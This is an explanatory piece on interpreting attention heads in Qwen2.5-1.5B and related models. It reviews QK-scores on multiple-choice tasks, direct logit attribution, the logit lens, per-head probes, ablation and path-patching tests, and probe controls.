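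In larger models, the QK-score is often much more accurate than the model's own answers. For Llama-3.1-8B it raised accuracy on HellaSwag from 39.2 to 64.0 per cent, which suggests that the model contained information its answers didn't use. There is little evidence of such unused information in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that its training included so much multiple-choice material that its own answers already make good use of the information it has. They point out that Qwen2.5-1.5B outperforms larger models. On the same instructed MMLU prompts, Llama-2-7B's own answers were right only 29.2 per cent of the time.

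In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the rotation did not appear to make a head's choice less dependent on the order of the options. The model was right both before and after shuffling on 49.3 per cent of MMLU questions, while the QK-score, which omits the rotation, was right both times on 45.9 per cent. However, the researchers chose the best head again after shuffling, so the QK-score's choices before and after may come from different heads. This could make the QK-score look less stable than a single head would be.

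The head and the model can have similar accuracy but get different questions right. With accuracies of 57.0 and 59.5 per cent on the same questions, they could both be right on anywhere from 16.5 to 57.0 per cent of them. Tulchinskii and colleagues counted the overlap for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a further-trained version of a larger Qwen2.5 model. On MMLU, only the head was right on 8.0 per cent of questions and only the model on 6.1 per cent. The same count for Qwen2.5-1.5B would show how often its final answer differs from the option selected using the head's vectors.

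### Heads 18-3, 20-4 and 21-11

The best heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B are in layers 16 to 22, closer to the end than in the Llama models. In the base version, three of them (18-3, 20-4 and 21-11) did well across the four sets of real questions. In both the base and Instruct versions, these three were also among the best on a synthetic task in English, Italian, French and Russian.

The synthetic task is to pick the option that corresponds to a given word, and one of the options is that same word. This requires no knowledge, so success in four languages shows only that these heads' vectors can match a repeated word in each language. The results on real questions are better evidence that the heads respond to meaning.

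These layers overlap with the cluster of induction heads in layers 14 to 20, but the usual induction rule can't explain the results from prompts without solved examples. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and in these prompts "Answer:" has not appeared before. In prompts with solved examples, an induction head would attend to the answer letter after an earlier "Answer:". Running the repeated-token test on heads 18-3, 20-4 and 21-11 would show whether they act as induction heads on other text.

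Heads 18-3 and 20-4 each use the first key-value head in their layer, and 21-11 uses the second. Five other heads in layer 18 therefore share 18-3's keys but have their own queries. If those five rank the options poorly, what distinguishes 18-3 from them must be in its query.

In layer 0, a key before rotation depends only on the token, and every option ends with the same token, so all six options should tie. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, all 28 heads in layer 0 choose A. Tulchinskii and colleagues describe this as a preference for position, but a program that returns the first of several tied options would give the same result. They also report that up to 25 of the 28 heads in a layer near the middle choose F, which they interpret as uncertainty because F means "I don't know". But F is always the last option, and its text in the paper's sample prompts is "None of the above", so this could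 be a preference for the end of the list.

Researchers can also search for select-and-copy heads without knowing the right answers. Tulchinskii and colleagues score each head by multiplying its average total attention to the options by the share of questions on which its top-ranked option differs from its most common one. A head that puts 0.40 of its attention on the options and ranks a letter other than its most common one first on 70 per cent of questions scores 0.28. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the head with the highest score on real questions was also consistently accurate. But a head would score just as highly if its top-ranked option varied with something irrelevant, such as the length of the options, and some high-scoring heads in Llama-3.1-8B did have low accuracy.

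### A score the model never computes

The model always rotates the last query and an option's key before comparing them. The QK-score omits this rotation, so apart from the factor $\sqrt{128}$, it is the attention score the head would give if both tokens were at the same position, which can't happen for two different tokens in a text. High accuracy shows that a dot product can extract information about the right option from the vectors, but not that the head attends to that option, since the rotation may change the ranking and most of the attention weight may go to a sink.

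A head that attends to the right option may not affect the answer. Tulchinskii and colleagues tested this by zeroing every head whose QK-score did better than chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell to near chance. In the Instruct version of that model and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, zeroing these heads did substantial damage, but zeroing the same number of random heads sometimes did about as much. They did not report this ablation for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so there is no direct evidence that the model uses heads 18-3, 20-4 or 21-11 to choose its answer.

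Activation patching would be a more specific test than zeroing. The test could use a question that the model correctly answers with "B" and a copy in which the texts of options B and C are swapped. If head 20-4 helps to select the option, inserting its output from the copy into the original should raise the score of "C" relative to "B".

### Splitting a score into features

A QK-score can show that a query and a key match, but not what they have in common. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) addresses this by introducing QK attribution, which breaks the attention score into parts. The method uses a sparse autoencoder to approximate each residual-stream vector as a sum of features. Each feature is a direction that ideally corresponds to something recognisable, such as "first name".

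Write the rescaled vector at the reading token as $\sum_i a_i f_i$ and the one at the attended token as $\sum_m c_m f_m$, each with a leftover error. Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ and $c_m$ measure how strongly the features are present. Because the score is a product of the two vectors, it splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$s_{t,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{128}} \sum_i \sum_m a_i c_m\,(W_Q f_i)^\top R\,(W_K f_m) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

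Suppose a head attends from the second "Aunt" in a text about Aunt Sally and gives "Sally" a score of 4. The split might attribute 3.0 of that score to the pair "current word is Aunt" and "previous word was Aunt", 0.8 to the pair "a relative's name should follow" and "first name", and 0.2 to everything else. In this invented example, the head relies mostly on exact repetition and slightly on the kind of word likely to come next.

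Kamath and colleagues found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about Aunt Mary Sue, the heads that helped predict "Sue" matched "Mary" with the token after the earlier "Mary". They also separately matched features for the names of aunts and uncles. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features at the tokens of option B. Part of that response came from a bias in the query, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text. They do so more strongly when the prompt requires a choice.

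The researchers also tested such explanations by changing features in the keys alone. In the Aunt Sally text, they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the keys of 3 to 10 per cent of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads. The model then predicted other common names for aunts. They got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads when they held the remaining heads' attention patterns fixed, presumably because other heads would otherwise have compensated.

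This method could help explain the strategies of induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Head 19-3 attends more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco" after a mention of the Alamo. Breaking down the difference between the two attention scores by feature would show which features favour "Antonio". Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that a score on its own doesn't explain why the head attends less to other tokens, and this breakdown would partly address that limitation.

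The rotation makes the method harder to apply to Qwen2.5-1.5B, because $R$ changes with the distance between tokens. The same two features can therefore contribute positively at one distance and negatively at another. Kamath and colleagues expect the method to extend to rotary encoding, but they describe it for standard attention, and their induction example doesn't consider position. Position may explain most of the behaviour of a head that favours the latest occurrence of a word. The rescaling before each layer is easier to handle, because RMSNorm divides the whole vector by one number that a researcher can record.

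The larger obstacle is finding autoencoders. Kamath and colleagues assume one for every layer's residual stream because they trace information through the whole model. Splitting a single head's scores requires only the autoencoder for the stream entering its layer. HuggingAnalist's *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct Sparse Autoencoders* provides four, trained on the outputs of layers 17, 18, 19 and 21, each with 24,576 features. They would cover heads in layers 18, 19, 20 and 22, including 18-3, 19-3 and 20-4, but not 21-11. All four are for the Instruct version and may fit the base version less well. Alibaba Cloud has announced an official set, Qwen-Scope, but it is for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models.

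An autoencoder's features don't necessarily mean anything. In *BrainPatch*, 09Catho trained an autoencoder on layer 18 of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and added a chosen feature to the residual stream. This changed the model's output, but adding a random direction of the same length changed it more. Before using a feature pair to explain attention, a researcher should check that changing the feature in the key shifts the head's attention weights more than a random change of the same size does.

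### From a head's output to a word's score

The output vector can be read in terms of words, because the final residual stream is a plain sum. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, write it as the token's embedding plus what every head and feed-forward layer has added. In the notation used here, with $m^\ell$ for the addition of the feed-forward layer in layer $\ell$:

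$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{27}\Big(\sum_{h=0}^{11} W_O^{\ell,h} z^{\ell,h} + m^\ell\Big)$$

The model applies RMSNorm to this vector, with root mean square $r(x_{\text{final}})$ and learned vector $g$, and takes the product with the embedding $u_w$ of each word $w$. Since every step except the division by $r(x_{\text{final}})$ is linear, a researcher can record that number during the run and divide each part of the sum by it. The direct contribution of one head to the score of $w$ is then

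$$d_w^{\ell,h} = \frac{u_w \cdot \big(g \odot W_O^{\ell,h} z^{\ell,h}\big)}{r(x_{\text{final}})}$$

This is direct logit attribution. Added over all heads, all feed-forward layers and the initial embedding, the contributions equal the word's score exactly.

Take the head from the "tick tock tick" example, which added (0.25, 1.27, 2.80) to a residual stream of (1.00, 0.20, −0.50). Suppose that nothing follows it except the final normalisation, and that $g$ is all ones. The sum has a root mean square of 1.73. If the vector for "tock" is (0, 1, 0.5) and the one for "tick" is (1, 0, 0.5), the scores split like this:

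| Source | "tock" | "tick" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.54 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Rest of the stream | −0.03 | 0.43 | −0.46 |
| Total | 1.51 | 1.38 | 0.13 |

The last column is the most useful. Adding the same amount to every word's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a contribution of 1.54 to "tock" is hard to interpret without knowing what the head adds to other words. Here the head adds 0.59 more to "tock" than to "tick".

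Ablating the head would have a different effect, because ablation also changes the final rescaling. Without the head, the remaining vector has a root mean square of 0.66, and the difference between the words falls from 0.13 to −1.22. This drop of 1.35 is more than twice the head's direct contribution.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the word vectors to the residual stream after an earlier layer:

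$$y_w^{(\ell)} = \frac{u_w \cdot \big(g \odot x^{(\ell)}\big)}{r(x^{(\ell)})}$$

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. A researcher can compare layers to find where a word becomes the top prediction, then look at the direct contributions of the heads in that layer.

Wiegreffe and colleagues used the lens on Qwen2.5-1.5B as it answered multiple-choice questions with three solved examples. (Their text names that model, but the chart captions name the Instruct version.) At layer 20, the model fairly strongly preferred "A", whatever the right answer. From layer 22 onwards, the scores developed in much the same way for all four letters. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the model first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the right labels at layer 23.

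An early "B" in the lens may therefore stand for something like "the second option", which later layers turn into whatever label the prompt uses. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in Olmo 7B Instruct, with one layer encoding the answer's position and a later one its label. They also found that only a few heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B contribute noticeably to the letters' scores. These readings are consistent with heads in layers 16 to 22 selecting an option and later ones producing its label, but nobody has traced this process in this model.

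The lens can miss information that later layers will use, because it detects only what already points in a word's direction. In Olmo, Wiegreffe and colleagues patched in each layer's output from a prompt with a different right answer. Patching layer 24 changed the answer, but the lens showed the largest rises in the right letter's score only at layers 26 and 29. They therefore treat a word's absence from the lens's results in early layers as uninformative.

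### The echo task

An informal study posted on a forum in 2026 combined the logit lens, direct logit attribution and zero ablation to investigate whether Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct uses the same heads when told to "repeat" a word as when told to "echo" it. Each prompt contained one of 44 words, as in "repeat the following word: cat" and "echo the following word: cat".

In the lens output, the word usually became the top prediction suddenly, at layer 22 or 23. With "echo", this happened at layer 22 for 15 words and at layer 23 for 17. For "cat", the top prediction at layer 21 was in one case a Chinese phrase meaning "please input here". The experimenter took this as a sign that the model had encoded the need to output something before it selected the word. Once the word was the top prediction, it rarely changed, except to lose a space or a capital letter.

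The direct contributions of layer 22's twelve heads to the score of "cat" ranged from −0.059 to +0.065. The largest of these would multiply the odds of "cat" against an otherwise unaffected word by only 1.07. Heads 3 and 4 were among the top three contributors for both instructions. But when the experimenter zeroed the heads one at a time, heads 2, 0 and 7 had the largest effects on the final score of "cat", with head 2 having the largest. The two methods also disagreed across the larger set of words.

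Head 22-2 gave about 90 per cent of its attention to the first token. This token can't have carried the word or the instruction to later positions, as the experimenter first suspected, because it comes before both and its vectors at any given layer were identical for the two instructions. The prompts begin with different words, so the software or the chat format probably added the same extra token to the front of both.

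### Why might head 22-2 matter?

The head's output can be split to show what could depend on the word. With $\tilde v_j$ for the value vector of token $j$ without the value bias, the output at the last token is

$$z = b_V + 0.9\,\tilde v_1 + \sum_{j \ge 2} A_j \tilde v_j$$

Anything specific to "cat" has to be in the last term, which has a total weight of 0.1. That term could still be the largest, because value vectors at attention sinks are often short.

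One explanation of the disagreement is that the head acts indirectly. It might write information about the word in a form that doesn't yet point towards it, which a later component might then convert. The feed-forward layer in layer 22 could do this immediately, because it reads the residual stream after the heads have added to it. The experimenter concludes that much of the processing happens in feed-forward layers, partly because later attention rarely changes the top word. But later heads can raise a word's score without changing the top word, and the study doesn't measure the feed-forward layers' direct contributions.

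The experimenter also raises another explanation, that later layers have come to rely on a constant. Zeroing the head removes $b_V + 0.9\,\tilde v_1$, which is present in all of these prompts, so the damage may have nothing to do with the word. The Gemma-2-2B experiment described earlier gives some reason to take this seriously, because zero and mean ablation gave conflicting results there with each of three separately trained autoencoders.

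The final rescaling may be a simpler explanation, because the experimenter recorded only the target word's score, which rescaling can also lower. If "cat" has a score of 20, dividing the final vector by a number 2 per cent larger lowers that score by about 0.4 but doesn't change the ranking of the words. That drop is six times the largest direct contribution in the layer. The difference between the scores of "cat" and "dog" would be much less sensitive to rescaling.

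Patching between words would separate the first two explanations. One could save the output of head 22-2 at the last token of the "dog" prompt and insert it into the "cat" prompt. If the head carries the word, "dog" should become more likely relative to "cat". If the head supplies only a constant, almost nothing should change, and replacing its output with the average over all the words should also do little damage.

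All the prompts share the instruction to repeat a word, so such an average would still keep any signal for that instruction. To test for it, one could take the output from a prompt of the same length that asks for something else, such as the opposite of the word. A drop in the score of "cat" relative to its opposite would suggest that the head carries information about the task.

The study also reports that head 2 was among the top three in whichever layer the word emerged, and that it always attended mainly to the first token. Heads 22-2 and 23-2 have separate query matrices and output slices, and their numbers only record the order in which the model's files store them, so the result doesn't mean that one head does the same job in several layers. Swapping heads 2 and 3 in layer 23, along with their query parameters and output slices, would change the numbering without changing any prediction.

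The match could easily be due to chance. If the same three of layer 23's twelve heads always have the largest effect when zeroed, head 2 has a one in four chance of being among them. The 17 words that emerged in that layer would then amount to a single coincidence, because they all test the same twelve heads.

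## What can a probe on a head's output establish?

Direct logit attribution measures only what a head's output adds to the scores of words. A head can also carry information that doesn't correspond to any word, such as whether the current stretch of text repeats the one before it. Researchers look for such information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts it from the model's internal vectors. An accurate probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but the model may never use it. Saanum and colleagues trained probes on every head of Qwen2.5-1.5B, then removed one of the high-scoring heads to see how this affected a later induction head.

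### Training one probe per head

The probes use the sequences described earlier, in which a few tokens recur in several fixed orderings. Each appearance of an ordering is a chunk. A chunk's label is 1 if the chunk before it had the same ordering and 0 otherwise, so if the orderings are A, A, C, B, B, the labels from the second chunk onwards are 1, 0, 0, 1.

The input is the head output averaged over the $V$ tokens of chunk $c$, and the probe is a logistic regression:

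$$\bar z_c = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t \in c} z_t, \qquad \hat p_c = \sigma(w \cdot \bar z_c + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the probe predicts "same" when the result is above 0.5. Training adjusts the 128 weights in $w$ and the constant $b$ but leaves the language model unchanged. It also penalises large weights. Each of the 336 heads has its own probe.

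Saanum and colleagues generated 64 sequences of 32 chunks each. In each sequence, 31 chunks have a predecessor, which gives 1,984 labelled chunks in total. They trained the probe on three quarters of these (1,488) and tested it on the other 496. On average, 7 in 31 chunks (23 per cent) match their predecessor, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 77 per cent of the time. They therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on matching chunks and the accuracy on non-matching ones. That probe would score 50 per cent on this measure.

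A label like "same as the previous chunk" means the same thing in every sequence, whatever the tokens, so one probe can learn from all of them. But the label doesn't quite match the information an induction head needs, because in A, B, A the third chunk is labelled "different" even though the head should attend to the first chunk. If the head's output distinguishes a repeated chunk, we can only infer that it represents which ordering the text is in.

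### Context-matching heads

Probes on several heads had a test accuracy above 90 per cent for second-order sequences. Accuracy for third-order chunks was lower, though still well above chance, and was higher in larger models. High third-order accuracy always appeared in later layers than high second-order accuracy. Saanum and colleagues call these heads context-matching heads, and suggest that the model must represent the small chunks before it can represent the larger ones made from them.

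They describe two example heads from Qwen2.5-1.5B, both with second-order accuracy above 90 per cent. In head 13-4, each token attends to the token right before it. In head 14-8, each token attends to the previous token and several before that, so the head's output mixes information from a longer run of tokens.

Head 13-4's attention pattern implies that it doesn't compare the chunks itself. If all of its attention weight is on the previous token, its output is $z_t = v_{t-1}$, which is a linear function of the rescaled residual stream at that token. A linear probe on the stream entering layer 13 could therefore read anything that a linear probe can read from the head's output. The comparison must have happened in an earlier layer, and head 13-4 moves the result one token along.

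The accuracy also suggests that the head passes on more than the identity of the previous token. Suppose its values depended only on identity. Averaged over a chunk of eight tokens, the output would contain the last token of the previous chunk and the first seven of the current one. Every chunk contains the same eight tokens, so this average can be written as

$$\bar z_c = \frac{1}{8}\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{8} v_m + v_{\text{last, previous}} - v_{\text{last, current}}\Big)$$

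If the two chunks match, the last two terms cancel. If they don't, a change from A to B shifts the average one way and a change from B to A shifts it the other way, and both changes are equally common in a shuffled sequence. A linear probe can separate only one of these shifts from the matching case, so at best it would classify every matching chunk and half of the others correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 75 per cent.

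It is less clear what the additional information is. When a chunk repeats its predecessor, every token last occurred eight places earlier. Early layers might record only that distance, and a probe could then be accurate even if the model didn't represent the orderings. A useful comparison would be a probe trained to tell whether the current chunk matches the one two chunks back, with the immediate predecessor always different.

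### Removing head 13-4

Saanum and colleagues then ablated head 13-4 and recorded the attention pattern of head 14-3, an induction head in the next layer. In the usual account of induction, a head that attends one token back only helps induction heads find successors. They reasoned that if head 13-4 did only this, ablating it should only affect how well head 14-3 attends to successors.

Head 14-3 still attended mostly to successor tokens, but it almost completely lost its ability to favour those from the right context. Other heads must therefore supply enough information for head 14-3 to find successors, while head 13-4 supplies something that head 14-3 needs to choose among them. The published curves average 84 random second-order sequences, with a stated chance level of 33 per cent.

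The ablation result is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because the ablation changes one head and measures the effect on another, while the probe shows a statistical association in recorded vectors. The result also provides a partial control, since attention to successors should have fallen along with attention to the right context if removing head 13-4 had simply disrupted layer 14.

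It doesn't establish that head 14-3 uses the property that the probe decodes. Consider two orderings, "p q r s" and "s q p r", in this text:

> p q r s | s q p r | p q

At the last "q", the head has two candidate successors, "r" and "p". The token before "q" distinguishes them, because "r" followed "p q" and "p" followed "s q". Head 14-3 might therefore lose the right context even if it received only the previous token's identity from head 13-4, provided that other heads supply the information its keys require. The experiment is evidence that contextual information passes through head 13-4, but this could be a two-token match instead of a representation of the whole ordering.

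The experiment tested only one pair of heads, and the paper doesn't report what happens to head 14-3 when another head in layer 13 is ablated. If the ablation set the output to zero, as in the paper's other experiments, mean ablation would be a useful check.

In a broader test, the researchers zeroed every head whose probe scored above 85 per cent. The model's predictions became much less accurate, and its induction heads attended to the right context less often. Zeroing the same number of random heads did much less damage. The researchers drew a new random set for each of the 32 sequences, excluding heads whose probes scored above 55 per cent.

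The comparison has two weaknesses. As in the ablation of all the induction heads, many of the random heads may attend mostly to a sink, which would make them a weak control. The high-scoring group could also include induction heads, because heads were selected only by probe score. Removing induction heads would damage the predictions directly, whether or not they help other heads match contexts. Excluding all induction heads from the group would fix this second problem.

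### What path patching would add

No other head lies between head 13-4 and head 14-3, because heads in the same layer don't receive one another's outputs. Head 13-4's output can reach layer 14 directly through the residual stream, or indirectly by changing what layer 13's feed-forward layer adds to the stream. By either route, it can affect head 14-3's query at the reading token or its keys at the candidate tokens. Ablating head 13-4 at every token changes all four of these paths at once.

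Path patching is a form of activation patching that changes only chosen routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences with the right name, sets out a version that would work here. Take the text above as the original, and let the new text end in "s q" instead of "p q". To test the query:

1. Run the model on both texts and record the values inside it.
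2. Run the original text again with the output of head 13-4 at the last "q" taken from the new text, and all other heads held at their original values.
3. Save the query that head 14-3 would compute in this run.
4. Run the original text once more, inserting only that query, and measure the result.

If the information travels through the query, head 14-3 should move its attention from "r" to "p". *Interpretability in the Wild* measures the effect on the model's logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of texts, but the attention weights would be a more direct measure here.

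*Interpretability in the Wild* holds the heads fixed but recomputes the feed-forward layers, so its procedure would combine the direct route with the one through layer 13's feed-forward layer. To isolate the direct route, a researcher would also have to hold that feed-forward layer at its original output. Any remaining effect would mean that head 14-3 directly reads what head 13-4 writes. If the effect disappeared, head 14-3 would need the feed-forward layer to convert head 13-4's output first.

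Testing the keys requires a different patch, applied at the earlier successors. Heads 14-0 to 14-5 share those keys, so head 14-3 would need its own copy to be patched alone. In GPT-2 Small, *Interpretability in the Wild* found two heads, 4.11 and 2.2, that affect the predictions through the induction heads' keys. Both attend mainly to the previous token. The same search found no significant effect through the queries. Qwen2.5-1.5B could work differently, particularly as head 14-3 doesn't need head 13-4 to find successors.

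Patching can also separate several kinds of information in one output. In the GPT-2 study, the output of certain heads steers later heads away from one of the names. By changing the names, their positions or both, the researchers found that position accounted for 2.31 points of the logit difference and the name itself for 0.99. A similar experiment on head 13-4 could change the previous token while keeping the chunk's match with its predecessor, or change the match while keeping the token.

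### Decodable information that the model doesn't use

Several studies have compared probes with interventions and found large disagreements. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, had 100 per cent accuracy at all 32 layers, although the causal effect was concentrated at layer 5. The probe's accuracy alone would give no reason to pick that layer.

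Probing and patching can disagree in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at the objects, but patching those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

A probe can also identify the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer in cases where a model had chosen the wrong candidate. The probe identified the right one 73.9 per cent of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

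Amnesic probing, introduced in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), measures how a model performs without a chosen property by removing only the information about it that a probe can find. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes an important control, which is to remove the same amount of random information and check that this harms performance less.

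For head 13-4, the simplest version would subtract from each output its component along the probe's weight vector:

$$z'_t = z_t - \frac{w \cdot z_t}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

Removing the probe's direction leaves the other 127 of the 128 directions unchanged. If head 14-3 then lost the right context, and removing a random direction had no such effect, the decoded property would be a much better candidate for what the head uses. If nothing changed, the same property might still be readable from another direction, so the researcher would have to train a new probe and repeat the removal. It would also be worth checking that the probe's direction is informative at single tokens, because the probe learned from averages over whole chunks.

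### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A flexible probe can score well by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a second task that has no meaning. They were predicting parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model based on recurrent networks. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by learning which word had which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. (This differs from the selectivity of an ablation, which compares damage across tasks.)

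A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The control task showed that the second probe could memorise much more, though both were about equally accurate on parts of speech. Dropout didn't reliably improve selectivity, but reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

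Comparisons between layers also need care, because accuracy and selectivity can rank them differently. A probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this control task. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best possible model for the control task would simply memorise each word's label, so the task has little in common with the real one.

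For the chunk probes, a control task could assign a random label to each ordered pair of orderings in a sequence. With four orderings there are 16 such pairs, and each occurs about twice per sequence. Saanum and colleagues don't report a control task or say whether chunks from one sequence could appear in both the training and test sets. If they could, the probe might recognise a pair from its training data. Keeping all chunks from a sequence in the same set would prevent this. But a linear probe with 129 parameters has little capacity to memorise 1,488 labels, so memorisation alone is unlikely to explain scores above 90 per cent.

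Shuffling the labels is a different control, which checks for errors in the procedure. When every label is random, nothing the probe learns carries over to new data, so a test accuracy clearly above chance means there is an error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, but Hewitt and Liang's control tasks give each word a consistent label, which the probe can memorise. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) recommends shuffling the labels, together with a check on position, thresholds chosen in advance, and planted signals of known strength.

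Planted signals are useful mainly when a probe fails. Failure can mean that the information is absent, that the probe is of the wrong kind, or that its training went badly. The calculation for head 13-4 shows how a probe can be of the wrong kind. A head that carried the last token of both chunks would often contain enough information to tell whether they match, but a linear probe on their difference couldn't exceed 75 per cent.

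### The best of 336 heads

When many heads are probed, some probes will score well by luck. On $n$ test items with two equally common labels, an uninformative probe averages 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, or 5 percentage points for 100 items. The best of 336 independent probes, one per head, will typically be about 2.9 standard deviations above the average. With 100 items, it would therefore score about 65 per cent even if no head contained any information about the labels.

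The experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B had about 496 test chunks, 112 of them matching. The standard deviation of the balanced accuracy is then about 2.7 points, and the best uninformative head would score about 58 per cent. Scores above 90 per cent are far above that, even allowing for some dependence between chunks from the same sequence. Luck is more likely to affect the ranking of heads with similar scores, which could be checked on a new set of sequences.

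If the residual stream already contains the information, many heads will pass some of it on, so a high probe score doesn't make a head special. Training the same probe on the stream entering layer 13 and on the outputs of all twelve heads in that layer would show whether head 13-4 stands out.

### Probing attention weights

In *Sentinel*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on attention weights to shorten long texts before another model answers questions about them. Their main version uses Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which, like Qwen2.5-1.5B, has 336 heads, in 24 layers of 14. For each head, they compute the share of the last prompt token's attention to the text that goes to each sentence. A single logistic regression then combines each sentence's 336 shares into a score.

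The training questions are ones that the model gets right with the text but wrong without it. Sentences that contain the answer or a supporting fact have positive labels. The researchers shuffled the sentences so that the probe couldn't rely on their positions.

Zhang and colleagues list seven heads with strongly negative weights in this regression. Four put 74 to 96 per cent of their attention on sinks, and the other three put 84 to 98 per cent on the question. None put more than 4 per cent on the supporting facts. The shares leave out attention to the question and the prompt's fixed wording, so for these heads they are often calculated from the very small amount that remains.

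A head can get a negative weight without suppressing a sentence. Suppose head X attends to relevant sentences but also favours long ones, while head Y only favours long ones. Subtracting Y's share from X's gives a better measure of relevance, so Y gets a negative weight even if the model doesn't use Y. A head's weight also depends on which other heads are in the regression.

The negative weights help the probe. With texts cut to 2,000 tokens and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answering, the average score over 12 tasks was 35.87. Setting the negative weights to zero without retraining reduced it to 34.71. Scores fell on eleven tasks and stayed the same on one, but NarrativeQA alone accounted for about two fifths of the total drop. This ablation changed the probe and left every head's output intact, so it shows that the attention weights of the negatively weighted heads help to rank sentences, but not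 whether the small model depends on those heads.

Another check gave the probe a different question about the same paper. On 100 questions about scientific papers, with the text cut to 256 tokens, the answers scored 6.92 with the different question and 29.62 with the right one. The selected sentences therefore depend on the question as well as the topic. A separate probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 35.82 on the 12 tasks, about the same as the probe for the smaller model, so the same kind of information can be read from the larger model's attention weights too.

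### Probing for kinds of reasoning

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, used a probe to look for heads that serve any of eight functions, including retrieval from the text, recall of knowledge, calculation and inference. They split 570 questions into 3,402 subquestions, each labelled with one function. They averaged each head's output over up to five important tokens in the model's answer. A single network with a hidden layer then predicted the function from all the heads' averaged outputs together, with an accuracy of 75 to 85 per cent, depending on the model.

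Ma and colleagues multiply each of the probe's inputs by the gradient of the probe's score for a function, and treat heads with large results as important for that function. The ranking therefore depends on what this particular probe learned, and the method gives no separate accuracy for each head. The probe for Llama3.1-8B has over 33 million weights in its first hidden layer alone, far more than the number of subquestions, and the paper reports no control task. The labels may also coincide with features of the answers. Calculations usually end in a number, for example, so a head that responds to digits could look like a head for arithmetic. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites evidence that accurate probes can exploit this kind of regularity in a task's format.

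The ablation check is therefore essential. The researchers multiplied the outputs of the selected heads by a small factor, such as 0.001, and counted how often the answer stayed nearly the same. They compared this with suppressing an equal number of random heads. The table gives the percentage of answers that survived in two models:

| Heads suppressed | Llama3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
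|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.71 | 83.84 | 75.29 | 53.54 |
| Retrieval | 8.24 | 33.33 | 38.24 | 57.58 |
| Recall | 75.29 | 38.38 | 71.18 | 30.30 |

In Qwen3-8B, the retrieval heads and the recall heads each matter mainly for their own function. In Llama3.1-8B, suppressing the retrieval heads damaged recall slightly more on this measure than suppressing the recall heads did. On a second measure, which scores how similar the answers are, suppressing the recall heads did more damage. Answering from memory still requires reading the question, so heads that retrieve information from the text may be necessary for both retrieval and recall.

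In a few cases, the selected heads mattered no more than random ones. In Llama3.2-3B, 80.10 per cent of calculations remained correct without the calculation heads, compared with 69.65 per cent without random heads. The probe had classified the subquestions for that model with 79.80 per cent accuracy, so its overall accuracy did not indicate that the heads it selected for calculation would matter no more than random ones.

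## Does a head's strategy hold on other text and in other versions of the model?

Researchers usually describe a head by its behaviour on test prompts, such as repeated random tokens or multiple-choice questions. Such prompts make up a tiny part of the text a model reads, so a description can be accurate for them and still miss most of what the head does. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the usual practice of choosing a task, finding the heads that matter for it and naming them after it, even though a head can have several functions.

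Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90 per cent of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of all its heads, placed side by side. Each feature direction $d$ then has one slice per head, and the share of the feature that belongs to head $h$ is

$$\frac{\lVert d_h\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert d_k\rVert}$$

For each head, they read texts in which the ten features with the largest shares were active. The estimate therefore depends on a person's judgement of which features are unrelated.

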